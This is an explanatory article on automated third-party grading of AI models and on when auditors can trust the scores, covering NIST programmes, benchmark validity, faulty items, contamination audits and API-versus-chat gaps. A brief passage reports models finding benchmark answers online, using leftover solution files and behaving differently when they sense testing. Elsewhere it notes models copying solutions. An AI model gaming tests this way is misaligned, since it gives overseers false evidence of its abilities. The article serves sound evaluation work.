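# Automated third-party grading of AI models and when auditors can rely on the scores

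## How an outside party grades an AI model

In automated third-party grading, someone other than an AI model's maker tests the model with software that sends it a set of standard tasks, marks the answers and turns the marks into a score or grade. The result may appear on a public leaderboard, in a procurement file or on a dashboard. In *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (July 2026), the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science says the method has spread because software can mark far more answers than people can and can apply the same test to different models in the same way. The Network, which brings together nine countries and the European Union, expects automated tests to be among the first that a new outside evaluator runs.

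### The parties and the basic terms

A third-party evaluator is a person or organization outside the developer that tests an AI model and reports the result. The developer usually controls who can access the model. One such evaluator in the United States is a government body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI agreed in May 2026 to let CAISI test their models before and after release. By then, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models the public had never seen.

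CAISI has since been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. Executive Gov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* reports that a recent executive order directs federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Older and newer documents therefore use different initials for the same body.

An auditor is an independent party that gives an opinion on a model or its developer, as some laws now require. Auditors can run their own tests, and they may also rely on scores that someone else produced, much as a financial auditor relies on a surveyor's valuation of a building. The reader of a score is whoever acts on it, usually with little other information. Federal agencies are one example. FedScoop's *GSA, NIST team up to evaluate AI before agency deployments* describes a March 2026 partnership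 in which CAISI helps the General Services Administration, the government's purchasing arm, choose and interpret benchmarks and test models in real federal work before agencies adopt them.

One organisation can hold several of these roles at once. For example, a bank that buys a model from a developer and tests it before use is both a third-party evaluator, because it is separate from the developer, and the reader of its own score.

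An outside evaluator may test either a model or a system. The model is the trained network, and the system is the product built on it, including its standing instructions, filters, tools and memory. Edwards notes that developers often give CAISI models with the safeguards reduced or removed, so that the government can see what the models can do in matters of national security. This is a sensible way to look for dangerous knowledge, but a poor way to find out how the product would answer an ordinary customer, who uses it with the safeguards on.

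An outside party can reach a model through an API (application programming interface), which lets software send prompts and collect the replies, or through a chat interface, the website or app where ordinary users talk to the model. Grading software nearly always uses an API because it can take thousands of prompts without anybody typing them.

A benchmark is a fixed set of test tasks, called items. DualChem, a recent chemistry benchmark that the company Scale AI developed with CAISSI, has 600 items, all questions that could serve a harmless or a harmful purpose. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that experts selected the questions, reviewers with doctoral-level knowledge checked them, and Scale then tested about 30 leading models on them. The models generally answered about half the questions correctly, and the best reached roughly 67 percent.

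The harness is the software that gives the model the benchmark's prompts, and sometimes tools and memory, and records its answers. An automatic grader then marks those answers. For a multiple-choice question, the grader only has to compare the model's letter with the correct one. An essay or a piece of medical advice has no single right answer, so evaluators often use an LLM judge, a large language model (LLM) that marks the answer using a rubric, which is a set of written criteria for what an answer must contain to earn each mark. Only the marking of individual answers is automated. People still write the questions and the rubric, and careful evaluators check a sample of the marks by hand.

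Some terms vary between documents. The International Network uses "evaluation" to mean a set of tasks that an evaluator gives a model. It acknowledges that others call this a "benchmark" and reserve "evaluation" for the whole exercise.

Disputes about scores are usually about reliability, construct validity or external validity. Reliability is whether repeating the same test gives the same result. Language models choose their words partly at random, so a second run over the same 600 questions will seldom reproduce every answer, and the score may move by a point or two even if the model hasn't changed. Construct validity is whether a test measures the quality it is said to measure, and external validity is whether its results hold outside the test. The International Network points out that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires evaluations to demonstrate external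 validity, reproducibility and internal validity (roughly, whether the test was soundly run on its own terms).

DualChem shows that construct validity can be in question even for a carefully made test. Madhu Sehwag, who led the research at Scale, told FedScoop that the team wanted to study, among other things, how much a language model adds to a novice's ability to produce something potentially helpful. A count of correct answers is only indirect evidence of this, because a model may know the chemistry but explain it in a way that a beginner cannot follow, or the beginner may lack the equipment and bench skills to use a perfect explanation. Measuring the effect directly takes a trial in which some human participants use the model and others do not, and the International Network treats such trials as a different kind of evaluation. The 67 percent score can therefore be accurate without establishing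 how much the model would help a novice.

### A grading pipeline from a patent

A grading pipeline is the chain of software steps from choosing tests to issuing a grade. *End-to-end measurement, grading and evaluation of pretrained artificial intelligence models* (US patent 12223063), by Cameron, Rao and four colleagues, describes one that a user operates through a graphical interface. It starts with what the model is for and works towards a grade. Justia's *Citigroup Patents* lists the owner as Citibank, N.A., the filing date as 10 June 2024 and the grant date as 11 February 2025.

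The steps are easier to follow with a case in mind. Suppose that a lender wants to use a bought-in model for answering customers' questions about mortgages and for summarising complaints. (The case is invented.)

The software first takes in these intended uses, which the patent calls application domains, and maps them to guidelines that define the model's operational boundaries. For the lender, these might include fair lending law, rules on personal data and a house rule that only qualified staff give financial advice. From the guidelines, the software generates assessment domains, the areas in which the model is assessed, such as equal treatment of applicants or protection of customers' details. Each assessment domain comes with benchmarks, which in the patent contain indicators of how far a model satisfies the guidelines, rather than the test questions the word usually suggests.

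Next, the software constructs assessments for each assessment domain, runs the model against them and assigns a grade. In our example, it might send the same mortgage enquiry many times, changing only the customer's name, and compare the replies. Finally, it displays grades for each application domain so the user can compare models. The lender might see a B for mortgage questions and an A for complaint summaries, next to the grades of a rival model.

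A grading pipeline that starts with the model's intended use at least requires someone to write that use down. Many published scores are based instead on a popular benchmark, with no explanation of how it relates to the intended use.

But every step in the chain is a judgement, and an early mistake carries through the later steps undetected. If the mapping leaves out a guideline, no assessment domain covers it and no question tests it, yet the final grade looks the same as if the model had passed. If the lender's staff later start using the model for letters to people in arrears, the B for mortgage questions doesn't cover that use. And since an assessment domain can bear on several uses, and a use on several assessment domains, some rule has to combine the marks into a single grade. If that rule is an average, a model that treats every applicant alike but leaks account numbers could still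 get a respectable grade.

Patent 12223063 is good evidence of how Citibank's engineers thought model grading could be organised. The patent office examines whether an invention is new, not obvious, and explained well enough for others to build it. It does not test whether the grades match how the models later behave at work, so the patent is no evidence that the grades are sound. Nor does it show that Citibank uses them.

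### A working programme: NIST's AI Technology Evaluation

One scheme in operation is the Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation (AITE), a public programme that NIST launched in July 2026. Its main feature is a sequestered test set, which the organisers keep from developers so that no model can have trained on it. In its overview and road map of 24 July, NIST (2026) says it wants to act as a neutral third party that hosts tests, to use data that cannot or should not become public, and to measure the state of the art in many tasks and fields.

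Participants join as either data providers or model providers. Data providers bring an original dataset that nobody else can access and a meaningful task to perform on it, and they receive measurements of how leading models do on that task. Model providers bring a model and learn how it does on a growing number of tasks, and how other models do on the same data with the same metrics. On its *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)* question-and-answer page, NIST promises to protect submitted data and models as controlled unclassified information, a government category for material that is sensitive but not classified.

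The first three tests come from quantum physics, genetics and public safety. MeriTalk's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program* notes that they are meant for large vision-language models, which take in pictures as well as words; in all three, the model receives text and an image and answers in text. NIST's *AITE Overview* gives the details:

| Test | The practical problem behind it | Trials | Metric |
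|---|---|---|---|
| Quantum dot control | Tuning tiny semiconductor devices that hold single electrons, now slow expert work | 641 | Mean squared error |
| Human genome variant curation | Checking places where a person's DNA differs from the reference genome | 10,000 | Average error rate |
| Public safety visual event recognition | Spotting emergencies in more imagery than people can watch | 3,000 | Detection cost function |

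"Score" refers to a different metric in each row. An error rate is the share of wrong answers. Mean squared error is the average of the squared differences between the model's numbers and the correct ones, so one large mistake counts more than several small ones. A detection cost function usually weights missed events and false alarms separately, then adds them up.

The penalty set for each kind of error can decide the ranking. For example, one model might miss 10 out of 100 real emergencies and raise 2 false alarms on 100 uneventful images, while another misses 2 and raises 10. If a miss and a false alarm each count as one point, the models tie at 12. If a miss counts ten times as much, the totals are 102 and 30, and the second model wins easily. A fire service and a shopping centre might reasonably set different penalties, so the ranking can change without any error in the marking.

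NIST plans to build the programme in four phases. In the first, it will accept very few further tests and models and focus on learning to work with outside partners. In the second, an early growth phase, it will add a small number of both, with an emphasis on variety in tasks and methods. In the third, an accelerated phase, it will add large numbers of both. The last phase is open-ended. NIST aims for a fully automated programme with hundreds of tests, covering academic, commercial and open-source models. The pace will depend on capacity and on who takes part.

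At launch, NIST's programme had three tests and results from only one model, so it could not yet compare models. NIST's overview lists that model only as "Example Model 1", an open-source model from the autumn of 2025.

NIST warns that performance on AITE's tasks should not be expected to carry over to new data and new tasks, though it adds that some generalisation "might be possible in some circumstances" once there are many datasets. It also says its reports must not be read as endorsing a product. A developer that advertised a good AITE result as proof of general competence would therefore be going against NIST's advice.

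Two features of the design will still affect how to read the scores when the programme is larger. First, taking part is voluntary, and NIST posts the results of all submitted systems with the names of the organisations behind them. A company that expects an embarrassing result can stay away, so the leaderboard will cover only the systems that organisations choose to submit. Second, in the early phases NIST will choose datasets partly by how easy they are to bring into the programme. This is practical, but it means the first tests will not be a fair sample of the work people want models to do.

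AITE also differs from the Citibank design by starting with a dataset and a task. It publishes a score for that pair, with the metric and a measure of uncertainty. It does not map uses to guidelines, and its planned leaderboard entries contain no overall grade. This means there are fewer places where an error could go unnoticed, but readers have to do more of the interpretation themselves. A laboratory that wants help with quantum dots gets a fairly direct answer, while the lender with mortgage questions gets none.

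### Software and guidance for evaluators

Instead of building their own pipeline, evaluators can use an open software framework such as Inspect, from the UK's AI Security Institute, or Moonshot, from Singapore's AI Verify Foundation. Both include many public benchmarks and handle model queries, errors and logging. The International Network recommends such frameworks because they help evaluators avoid the mistakes that come with writing their own code and make runs easier for others to repeat. Because the frameworks also make it easy to run a benchmark without much thought, the Network asks evaluators to write down what they expect each benchmark to measure, and how that relates to their purpose, before they pick one.

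The Network's paper is one of two guidance documents that bear directly on automated grading. The Network began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and has since refocused its work on the science of evaluation. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. The paper is for third-party evaluators who use existing tests. It covers setting an objective, selecting tests, designing the procedure, adjusting prompts and settings to draw out what the model can do (elicitation), writing the code, running it and finding the faults.

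The paper's exclusions matter to an auditor as much as its contents. It does not cover attempts to break a model's safeguards, tests of AI agents that carry out long tasks with tools, assessments that need a specialist's judgement, human uplift studies, the new field of open-world evaluations or how to build new tests. It excludes propensity evaluations, which measure how likely a model is to behave in a certain way rather than what it can do. It also does not explain how to interpret results, so even if an evaluator followed every recommendation, an auditor would still have to work out what the score means.

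The other document is NIST AI 800-2, *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models*. CAISI wrote it and released it as an initial public draft on 30 January 2026, with comments open until 31 March. NIST's announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, describes three parts: defining objectives and selecting benchmarks, implementing and running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting the results. With the third part, the draft covers more of what a reader of scores needs than the Network's paper does. The draft is mainly for technical staff at organisations that evaluate AI, including developers, deployers and third-party testers, though CAISI also invited comments from people who only use the reports, such as procurement specialists.

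NIST AI 800-2 appears to still be a draft. The International Network's paper, published almost six months after the draft, still links to the initial public version. A claim that a test "complies with NIST AI 800-2" therefore means that it follows a voluntary draft that may change. Agreement between the two documents is not independent confirmation, because the Network based its paper on the draft, as it acknowledges.

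Like the Network's paper, the draft concentrates on capabilities. Researchers at Princeton University quoted its introduction on this point in a comment and urged NIST to widen the scope. They argued that accuracy is a necessary but not sufficient objective, and that reliability should be a separate one. The objection has some merit for anyone who has to approve a model, because an average accuracy of 90% could describe a model that fails on a random tenth of questions or one that answers the same important question differently each time. CAISI concedes that automated benchmarks cannot meet every evaluation objective, and recommends them mainly as a common tool for when time, expertise or money is short.

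NIST has begun to fill some of the gaps with other publications. In August 2026 it released a draft on how organisations can build their own assessments, which the International Network had not covered. ANSI's *NIST seeks comments on new AI evaluation framework* (2026) describes a four-stage method, called TEVV-Athlon, for assembling a set of test events to suit an organisation's aims. (TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation.) In November, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announced a further draft, on which CAISSI asked for comments; "SI" stands for "super intelligence", a term from the new official vocabulary. Another NIST publication, AI 800-3, uses data from 22 leading models on three well-known benchmarks to show that a more elaborate statistical model can often estimate the uncertainty of a score more precisely than current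 techniques.

### Where a score can go wrong

Take the invented lender again, with its B for mortgage questions, and follow the grade from the beginning.

Automated grading can go wrong at the design stage, if the tests do not measure what the grade is supposed to represent. The International Network warns that automating encourages evaluators to test qualities that a machine can mark easily instead of the one they care about. For example, a quiz on mortgage terms is easy to mark, but it is harder to judge whether a worried customer comes away with a correct understanding of the loan. The test items may also have been in the model's training data (contamination), in which case a high mark partly reflects memory.

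The evaluator then needs access to the model. The lender's customers will use a chat window with the lender's instructions and filters in place, while the grading software probably accessed the bare model through an API. Even the bare model can have materially different capabilities depending on which company hosts it. The wording of the prompt, the amount of reasoning the evaluator allows and the tools in the harness can also raise or lower the score of an unchanged model.

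Marking also introduces errors, especially when an LLM judge grades free text, and the Network wants evaluators to check such judges against human marks on a representative sample. The evaluator then combines the marks. Counting an item as passed if the model gets it right at least once in five tries gives a higher score than averaging the five, and a letter grade doesn't show which method the evaluator used.

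The model's own behavior can also make a score unreliable. Models have searched for benchmark answers online and picked up solution files left in the test environment, and some behave differently when the input suggests that they are being tested. Even without these problems, a test score may not hold for real customers, who misspell things, change the subject and come back the next day with incomplete information.

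An auditor usually arrives after these steps are finished and is given a grade, such as a B. Whether anyone can still trace that grade back to the individual answers depends on how much access and computing power the auditor gets, what records the evaluator kept, and whether the evaluator was free to report a lower grade.

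## Whether the tests measure what the grade claims

A grade is often a broad claim, such as "safe for customer service", but grading software can only mark answers to particular questions. Someone has to define the quality being claimed, choose a task to stand in for it, and write or collect the test items. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) treat a benchmark as a task and a metric that together represent a "phenomenon", their word for the quality a benchmark is meant to measure. They then ask whether the results support what people claim about that phenomenon.

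### From a broad claim to a list of questions

Suppose the lender from the earlier example wants to know whether its mortgage assistant is safe for customer service. Its staff decide that the main danger is a customer acting on a wrong figure, so they define safety as giving correct information about fees, rates and deadlines. They can test that, but an assistant that meets this definition could still leak account details or fail to detect that a customer is in financial trouble.

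The graders have the model answer a single written question with the loan terms in the prompt, which leaves out customers who ask three things at once or describe the wrong loan. They take 200 items from the lender's help pages, which deal mostly with standard mortgages and hardly mention unusual ones. The software marks an answer as correct if it contains the right figure, so "£150" and "£150, but only if you repay before June" get the same mark, even if the condition is what the customer most needs to know.

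The model gets 188 of the 200 questions right, or 94%. This shows the lender that its model usually gives the right figure when a customer asks one clear question about a standard mortgage. Certifying the model as "94% safe for customer service" would still be wrong, even though each step was reasonable and the marking was accurate.

The International Network asks evaluators to acknowledge what their definition leaves out and to measure each part of the definition separately. The lender would then report one score for correct figures and another for privacy, and say that it had not tested how the assistant treats customers in difficulty.

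### What a review of 445 benchmarks found

Bean and colleagues examined how published benchmarks handle these steps. They started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences in machine learning and language processing, published between 2018 and 2024. Of these, 2,189 mentioned "benchmark" and either "language model" or "LLM" in the title or abstract. The researchers used GPT-4o mini, a small language model, to remove off-topic papers, which left 522. A team of 29 specialists then kept the 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one, and answered a questionnaire about each one's phenomenon, task, metric and claims.

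Most papers (78.2%) defined the quality they set out to measure, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested, so about 41% of all the benchmarks had a widely agreed definition. "Harmlessness", for example, has many competing definitions. In addition, 61.2% measured a quality made up of several abilities, where a single score can hide which ability is weak.

Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Of all the benchmarks, 12.3% took their items entirely from data that was easy to get, and another 27.0% did so in part. This can skew the results. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics exam that bans calculators and so uses numbers that are easy to handle on paper. A good score on it does not predict how well a model calculates with larger numbers.

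Only 53.4% of the papers gave evidence that their benchmark measures what it should, and only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

The most common metric was exact matching, which accepts an answer only if it is identical to the one in the key. It appeared in 81.3% of the benchmarks, and 40.7% used nothing else. This fits the International Network's warning that automation favours whatever is easy to mark. It doesn't prove the warning right, because exact matching suits some qualities, such as arithmetic. The Network wants evaluators to treat the decision to automate as a separate step in the design, and to ask whether automation distorts what they are trying to measure. It considers automated tests particularly useful as a baseline or for screening, with people reviewing the results from time to time.

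The review counts weaknesses in how researchers designed and described their benchmarks, but it doesn't measure how far any particular score is off. The coding also required judgement. When a second specialist coded 46 of the papers, agreement averaged 0.524 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, so small differences between the percentages mean little. The review may also miss benchmarks that companies release without peer review.

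Bean and colleagues turned their findings into an eight-part checklist, which evaluators can also apply to existing benchmarks. They tried it on GSM8K, a popular set of grade-school mathematics problems, and judged the benchmark generally valid for measuring performance on such problems. They were less comfortable with treating the score as a measure of "logical reasoning", because the problems also require reading comprehension and arithmetic.

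An auditor with scores from many models can also check whether a benchmark agrees with other tests of the same quality (convergent validity) and differs from tests of other qualities (discriminant validity). If the marks for "customer safety" correlate as closely with a general knowledge quiz as with another safety test, the lender may have learned only which models are more capable overall. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) adapts these two checks to 56 AI benchmarks.

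### Faulty items

Even a well-chosen task gives misleading scores if the items are faulty. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems from open-source projects. The model reads a description of a bug and changes the code, and hidden tests check whether the change works. OpenAI built the set in 2024 by having three engineers review each of 1,699 candidate problems.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a second check, on 138 problems that its o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and OpenAI concluded that 59.4% had serious faults. In 35.5% of the 138, the hidden tests were so strict that they rejected correct solutions. One test requires a function called "get_annotation", which the problem description never mentions, so a correct solution that uses another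 name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests covered features that the description left out.

The 59.4% applies only to the 138 problems OpenAI audited. OpenAI chose them because a model kept failing them, and such problems are the most likely to have overly strict tests. The 59.4% amounts to about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark's 500. The true share may be higher, since the audit did not cover the other 362. The audit was also poorly suited to finding tests that are too lenient, because models tend to pass those.

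If all 82 problems were impossible, the highest score a model could earn honestly would be about 84%. The best score at the time was 80.9%, which would have left little room to tell strong models apart.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement but retracted that advice in July 2026 in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automatic filter had flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as possibly broken. AI agents investigated these, with a researcher making the final decision, and counted 200 as broken (27% of the public tasks). Software engineers, with five reviewing each task, counted 249 (34%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. Neither count includes faults that the filter missed. The biggest disagreement was over lenient tests, which the engineers marked as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks and the agents in 4.1%.

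OpenAI has a stake in these findings because overly strict tests lower its own models' scores. But the SWE-bench Verified problems it cites are public, so others can check them.

FrontierMath, from the research organisation Epoch AI, is a set of very hard mathematics problems, most of them unpublished. At its launch, *FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024) reported that second reviews of a random sample had found errors in about 1 in 20 problems. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, the update of 12 June corrected 135 of the earlier 350 problems and removed another 12, a total of 42%.

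| Benchmark | Items | What the reviewers examined | Faulty items | Share of the whole set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 138 that o3 often failed | About 82 | At least 16% |
| SWE-bench Pro (public part) | 731 | 286 that a filter flagged | 200 (agents) or 249 (engineers) | 27% or 34% |
| FrontierMath | 350 | The full set, with AI help | 147 | 42% |

The three shares are not directly comparable because the reviewers looked for faults in different ways. FrontierMath's 5% and 42% may also count different kinds of error, and the set has grown since 2024. Still, the gap is large enough to cast doubt on any early error estimate for very difficult items, even when experts have reviewed them. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the corrected version shows a significant increase in AI mathematics capabilities. This would be expected if wrong answers in the key had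 been lowering scores, although newer models may account for some of the increase.

### Contamination and the CleanScore audit

Faulty items can also reward contamination. OpenAI noticed that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 SWE-bench Verified problems that the company considered almost impossible. The hidden tests for one problem require a setting called "edit_only", which the problem description does not explicitly ask for. The model's written reasoning shows that it remembered the setting from a later version of the software. An equally skilled model without that memory would probably have failed.

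OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, over 15 turns about each problem. All three reproduced the official fix or exact details of the description for some problems, and Google's model once did so when given only the problem's ID number. This is strong evidence that those problems were in the models' training data, but it does not show how many points that exposure added to their scores.

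In *CleanScore*, Opoku and Banahene (2026) try to measure part of that gain from outside by comparing results on published questions with results on reworded versions. Their method needs only a record of which answers were right and wrong.

The auditor first draws a random sample of published questions and prepares two new versions of each. In the study, a language model wrote the new versions, a script checked them, and the authors later read some. For GSM8K, the new versions change the names and sentence structure but keep the numbers, logic and answer. For ARC-Challenge, a multiple-choice science test, they change the question but keep the four options.

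The model then answers all three versions. For each question, the auditor subtracts the average mark for the two rewordings from the mark for the original. If the model gets the original and only one rewording right, the result is 1 − ½ = ½. The public-form advantage is the average of these results over all the sampled questions. A positive figure means the model did better on the published wording.

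A lower score on reworded questions does not alone show contamination, because the rewording may have made them harder or clumsier. Opoku and Banahene cite work by Xiao and Cheng in which clean models scored about 21 points higher on the original items of the HellaSwag benchmark than on paraphrases. CleanScore therefore includes negative controls, which are cases where the effect under study cannot occur. The controls were 60 new mathematics problems and 40 new science questions, each with two rewordings. None had ever been public, so a gap between the versions can only come from the rewording or from chance.

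The rewording might still affect the published questions differently from the new ones. Nobody can observe how a contaminated model would have done without the contamination, so the auditor has to assume a limit on this difference, which Opoku and Banahene call the transport radius, ρ. If the public-form advantage lies between L and U, and the gap on the control questions lies between L′ and U′, then the part due to exposure lies between L − U′ − ρ and U − L′ + ρ.

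For example, suppose the public-form advantage is between 2 and 10 points, the control gap is between −3 and 5, and the radius is 2. The lower sensitivity bound is 2 − 5 − 2 = −5 points, and the upper is 10 + 3 + 2 = 15. The auditor reports contamination-like behaviour only if both the range for the public-form advantage and the range between the sensitivity bounds exclude zero. Here the second range includes zero, so the auditor makes no claim.

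Choosing the radius takes judgement, so the auditor reports the bounds for several radii. In simulations where the true difference was 5 points, the bounds contained the right answer only 44.5% of the time with a radius of zero, but almost always with a radius of 5.

Opoku and Banahene audited five open models on 200 questions from each of two benchmarks, GSM8K and ARC-Challenge. None of the ten results met the rule for a claim, but the rule is a weak detector. In simulated audits of the same size with a built-in ten-point advantage, it raised a claim in only 5% of cases on GSM8K and 11% on ARC-Challenge. With 800 questions and 200 controls, the GSM8K figure rose to 58%.

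A more basic limit of the method appeared when the researchers contaminated models on purpose. They gave four small models extra training on the published wording of 100 GSM8K questions, and repeated this four times for each model. Accuracy rose by 25 points on the leaked wording and by 19 points on rewordings the models had never seen, both relative to questions left out of the training. CleanScore measures only the difference between these two gains, about 6 points, so it misses an estimated 76% of the effect (95% interval 50% to 113%).

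One of the four models, StableLM-2, gained more on the reworded questions than on the originals, so the audit would have found no sign of a leak. On ARC-Challenge, a leak raised the model's score by 49 points, but the model still scored 2 points lower on the original questions than on the reworded ones, because it had memorised the text of the correct options and the rewordings left that text unchanged.

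A clean result from CleanScore therefore puts an upper bound on how much a model gains from familiar wording, but it is much weaker evidence about how much the model gains from having learned the question and its answer. A developer could train a model on paraphrases and still pass. A model may also benefit from practising many problems of the same type. Opoku and Banahene point to GSM1k, a set of new problems in the style of GSM8K, on which some model families scored up to 8% lower than on GSM8K while others scored about the same.

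CleanScore was tested with concentrated, deliberate leaks in models with fewer than two billion parameters, so it is unclear how much it would miss in large commercial models. For evidence that a model has trained on a benchmark, Opoku and Banahene recommend a test by Oren and colleagues. It checks whether the model assigns a higher probability to the items in their published order than in a shuffled one, which a clean model would not be expected to do. The test requires access to these probabilities, which some APIs don't provide.

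### Secret and public tests

Keeping the questions from developers, as NIST does in AITE, protects against contamination more directly than trying to detect it afterwards, but fewer people can find the mistakes. Only 12 FrontierMath problems are public, so outsiders could not check most of the answers. Epoch learned how many were wrong from its own review, a year and a half after the launch.

Anyone can inspect the public tasks in SWE-bench Pro. In the online discussion *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, one person describes auditing the whole set and finding that 15–24% of the cases were unsolvable. This is one person's account, but the range is not far from OpenAI's later estimate. They reported the problem to the benchmark's maintainers and got no reply.

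Public access lets people check a test, but someone still has to do the checking and someone has to act on the results. SWE-bench Verified had been public for 18 months when OpenAI announced its audit. Public material is also easier to copy. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, which ranks AI models, had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

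A developer may also have access to a test that is described as private. OpenAI commissioned and owns 300 FrontierMath questions. Besiroglu and colleagues disclose in their conflict-of-interest statement that OpenAI has the questions and solutions, apart from 50 solutions that Epoch held back for testing. This gives OpenAI access that its competitors lack, though it does not show that OpenAI trained its models on the material. When a test set is called private, an auditor should ask who has had the questions and the answers.

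As a compromise, evaluators can keep the scored items secret but let an independent reviewer read a random sample in confidence. The sample should include items that models pass, since lenient tests will mostly be among those. Bean and colleagues recommend keeping some items back even when the rest of a benchmark is public. If the two parts are equally difficult, a much higher score on the public part is a warning sign. Evaluators can also publish secret items once they stop using them, so anyone can check the answers behind earlier scores.

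## Testing through an API and through the chat interface

Grading software usually sends test items to a model through an API, but most people who use ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini type into a chat interface. A score from one applies to the other only if both give similar answers to the same questions. Several research teams have tested whether they do by sending identical prompts through both.

### What happens between a message and the reply

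When someone asks ChatGPT about a loan, the service may use their subscription, or an experiment the company is running on some users, to decide which model gets the message (routing). It adds text the user doesn't see, including a system prompt with the company's standing instructions to the model and perhaps details saved from earlier conversations. The company also decides how long the model may reason before replying. The model may search the web or use another tool. A filter may then block the answer or replace it with a standard message, and the interface formats the result.

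A plain API call skips most of what the chat interface adds. The software sends only the text the evaluator wrote, without memory of other conversations, hidden chat instructions or any tools the evaluator didn't supply. The call still goes through the company's account checks and servers, and the company may filter there too, so an API test doesn't test the model in isolation.

Which route to test depends on the product. The hypothetical lender's customers use its mortgage assistant, not the ChatGPT website, so the lender needs to test the finished assistant rather than the website or the plain API.

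### The Stanford comparison

In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026), Wang, Baumann and colleagues at Stanford University sent the same questions to seven chat products and to the closest matching API models. They tested two versions of ChatGPT (GPT 5.3 Instant and GPT 5.4 Thinking), three of Claude (Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6) and Gemini 3 Flash in its fast and thinking modes. They collected the answers between 6 March and 24 May 2026.

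Six of the nine benchmarks measure general abilities. Together they have 28,659 items, too many to put through a chat window repeatedly, so the researchers used a published selection of 858 especially informative ones. They added 200 questions on social stereotypes (BBQ), 200 on expert knowledge (AA-Omniscience) and 100 pairs of stories about personal conflicts (AITA). The narrator is in the right in one story of each pair and in the wrong in the other. A model that sides with the narrator both times is probably agreeing with whoever is asking, which researchers call sycophancy. The AITA score is the share of pairs on which the model avoids this.

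The researchers sent every question through both the API and the chat interface five times. Companies can change a model overnight, so the software waited until all the chat windows and API connections were ready, then submitted each question to all of them within seconds. Each trial used a new browser profile and each question a new chat. The researchers turned off memory and personalisation, and for ChatGPT and Claude they also turned off web search and other tools. They couldn't switch off Gemini's web search, so they began every Gemini prompt, on both routes, by asking the model not to use it. They stripped the formatting from the chat replies and marked all the answers with the same software. One researcher then checked 1,280 of the marks by hand, mostly on answers scored as wrong, and agreed with 98.7% of them.

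The paper is inconsistent about how the BBQ questions were run. According to an appendix, they ran one after another in a single session, so later questions had the earlier conversation as context. This could have lowered the chat scores, but when the researchers reran BBQ on two systems with a fresh request for each question, the results hardly changed. Claude Haiku scored 83.1% instead of 84.0%, and GPT 5.3 Instant scored 93.7% instead of 93.9%.

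To estimate the average gap, the team used a mixed-effects model, a type of regression that allows for the same questions, benchmarks and systems appearing many times in the data:

y = β₀ + β₁x + γ₀ⱼ + γ₁ⱼx + uₖ + vₗ + ε

Here y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and x is 1 for the API and 0 for the chat interface. β₀ is the baseline accuracy in chat, and β₁ is the API's average advantage, which the researchers wanted to estimate. The other terms account for differences that could obscure that advantage. γ₀ⱼ represents how much easier or harder benchmark j is than average, and γ₁ⱼ represents how much larger or smaller the API's advantage is on that benchmark. uₖ represents how good system k is overall, vₗ how difficult question l is, and ε the remaining variation.

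The API's advantage over the chat interface was 3.4 percentage points (95% interval 1.2 to 5.6) in a mixed-effects model that treats the nine benchmarks as a sample. Resampling the questions while keeping the benchmarks fixed gave 3.2 points and a much narrower interval, 2.8 to 3.6, which applies only to these nine benchmarks. The model's wider interval is the better guide to what another set of benchmarks might show. It is a weaker guide to other companies' products, because the model doesn't let the gap vary by system.

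Answers were also less repeatable in chat. Test-retest agreement, the chance that two runs of the same question get the same mark, averaged 96.9% through the API and 94.8% in chat. For example, if a model gets a question right in four runs out of five, agreement on that question is 60%, because six of the ten possible pairs of runs match.

### Where the gap is large and where it reverses

All seven systems scored higher on average through the API. The difference ranged from 1.9 points for Gemini 3 Flash in thinking mode to 4.6 for GPT 5.4 Thinking, which also had the largest gap in test-retest agreement, at 5.6 points. The benchmarks varied more:

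| Benchmark | What it tests | API score (%) | Chat score (%) | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | Science questions | 99.0 | 98.6 | 0.32 |
| GSM8K | School mathematics | 98.7 | 97.0 | 0.07 |
| HellaSwag | Picking a sensible ending | 94.4 | 93.5 | 0.75 |
| MMLU | Academic subjects | 94.7 | 93.2 | 0.11 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 92.0 | 89.1 | 0.96 |
| WinoGrande | Filling a blank by common sense | 93.8 | 88.5 | 0.50 |
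| BBQ | Avoiding social stereotypes | 93.3 | 91.1 | 0.46 |
| AA-Omniscience | Expert knowledge | 49.9 | 46.0 | 0.96 |
| AITA | Avoiding sycophancy | 79.1 | 67.2 | 0.50 |

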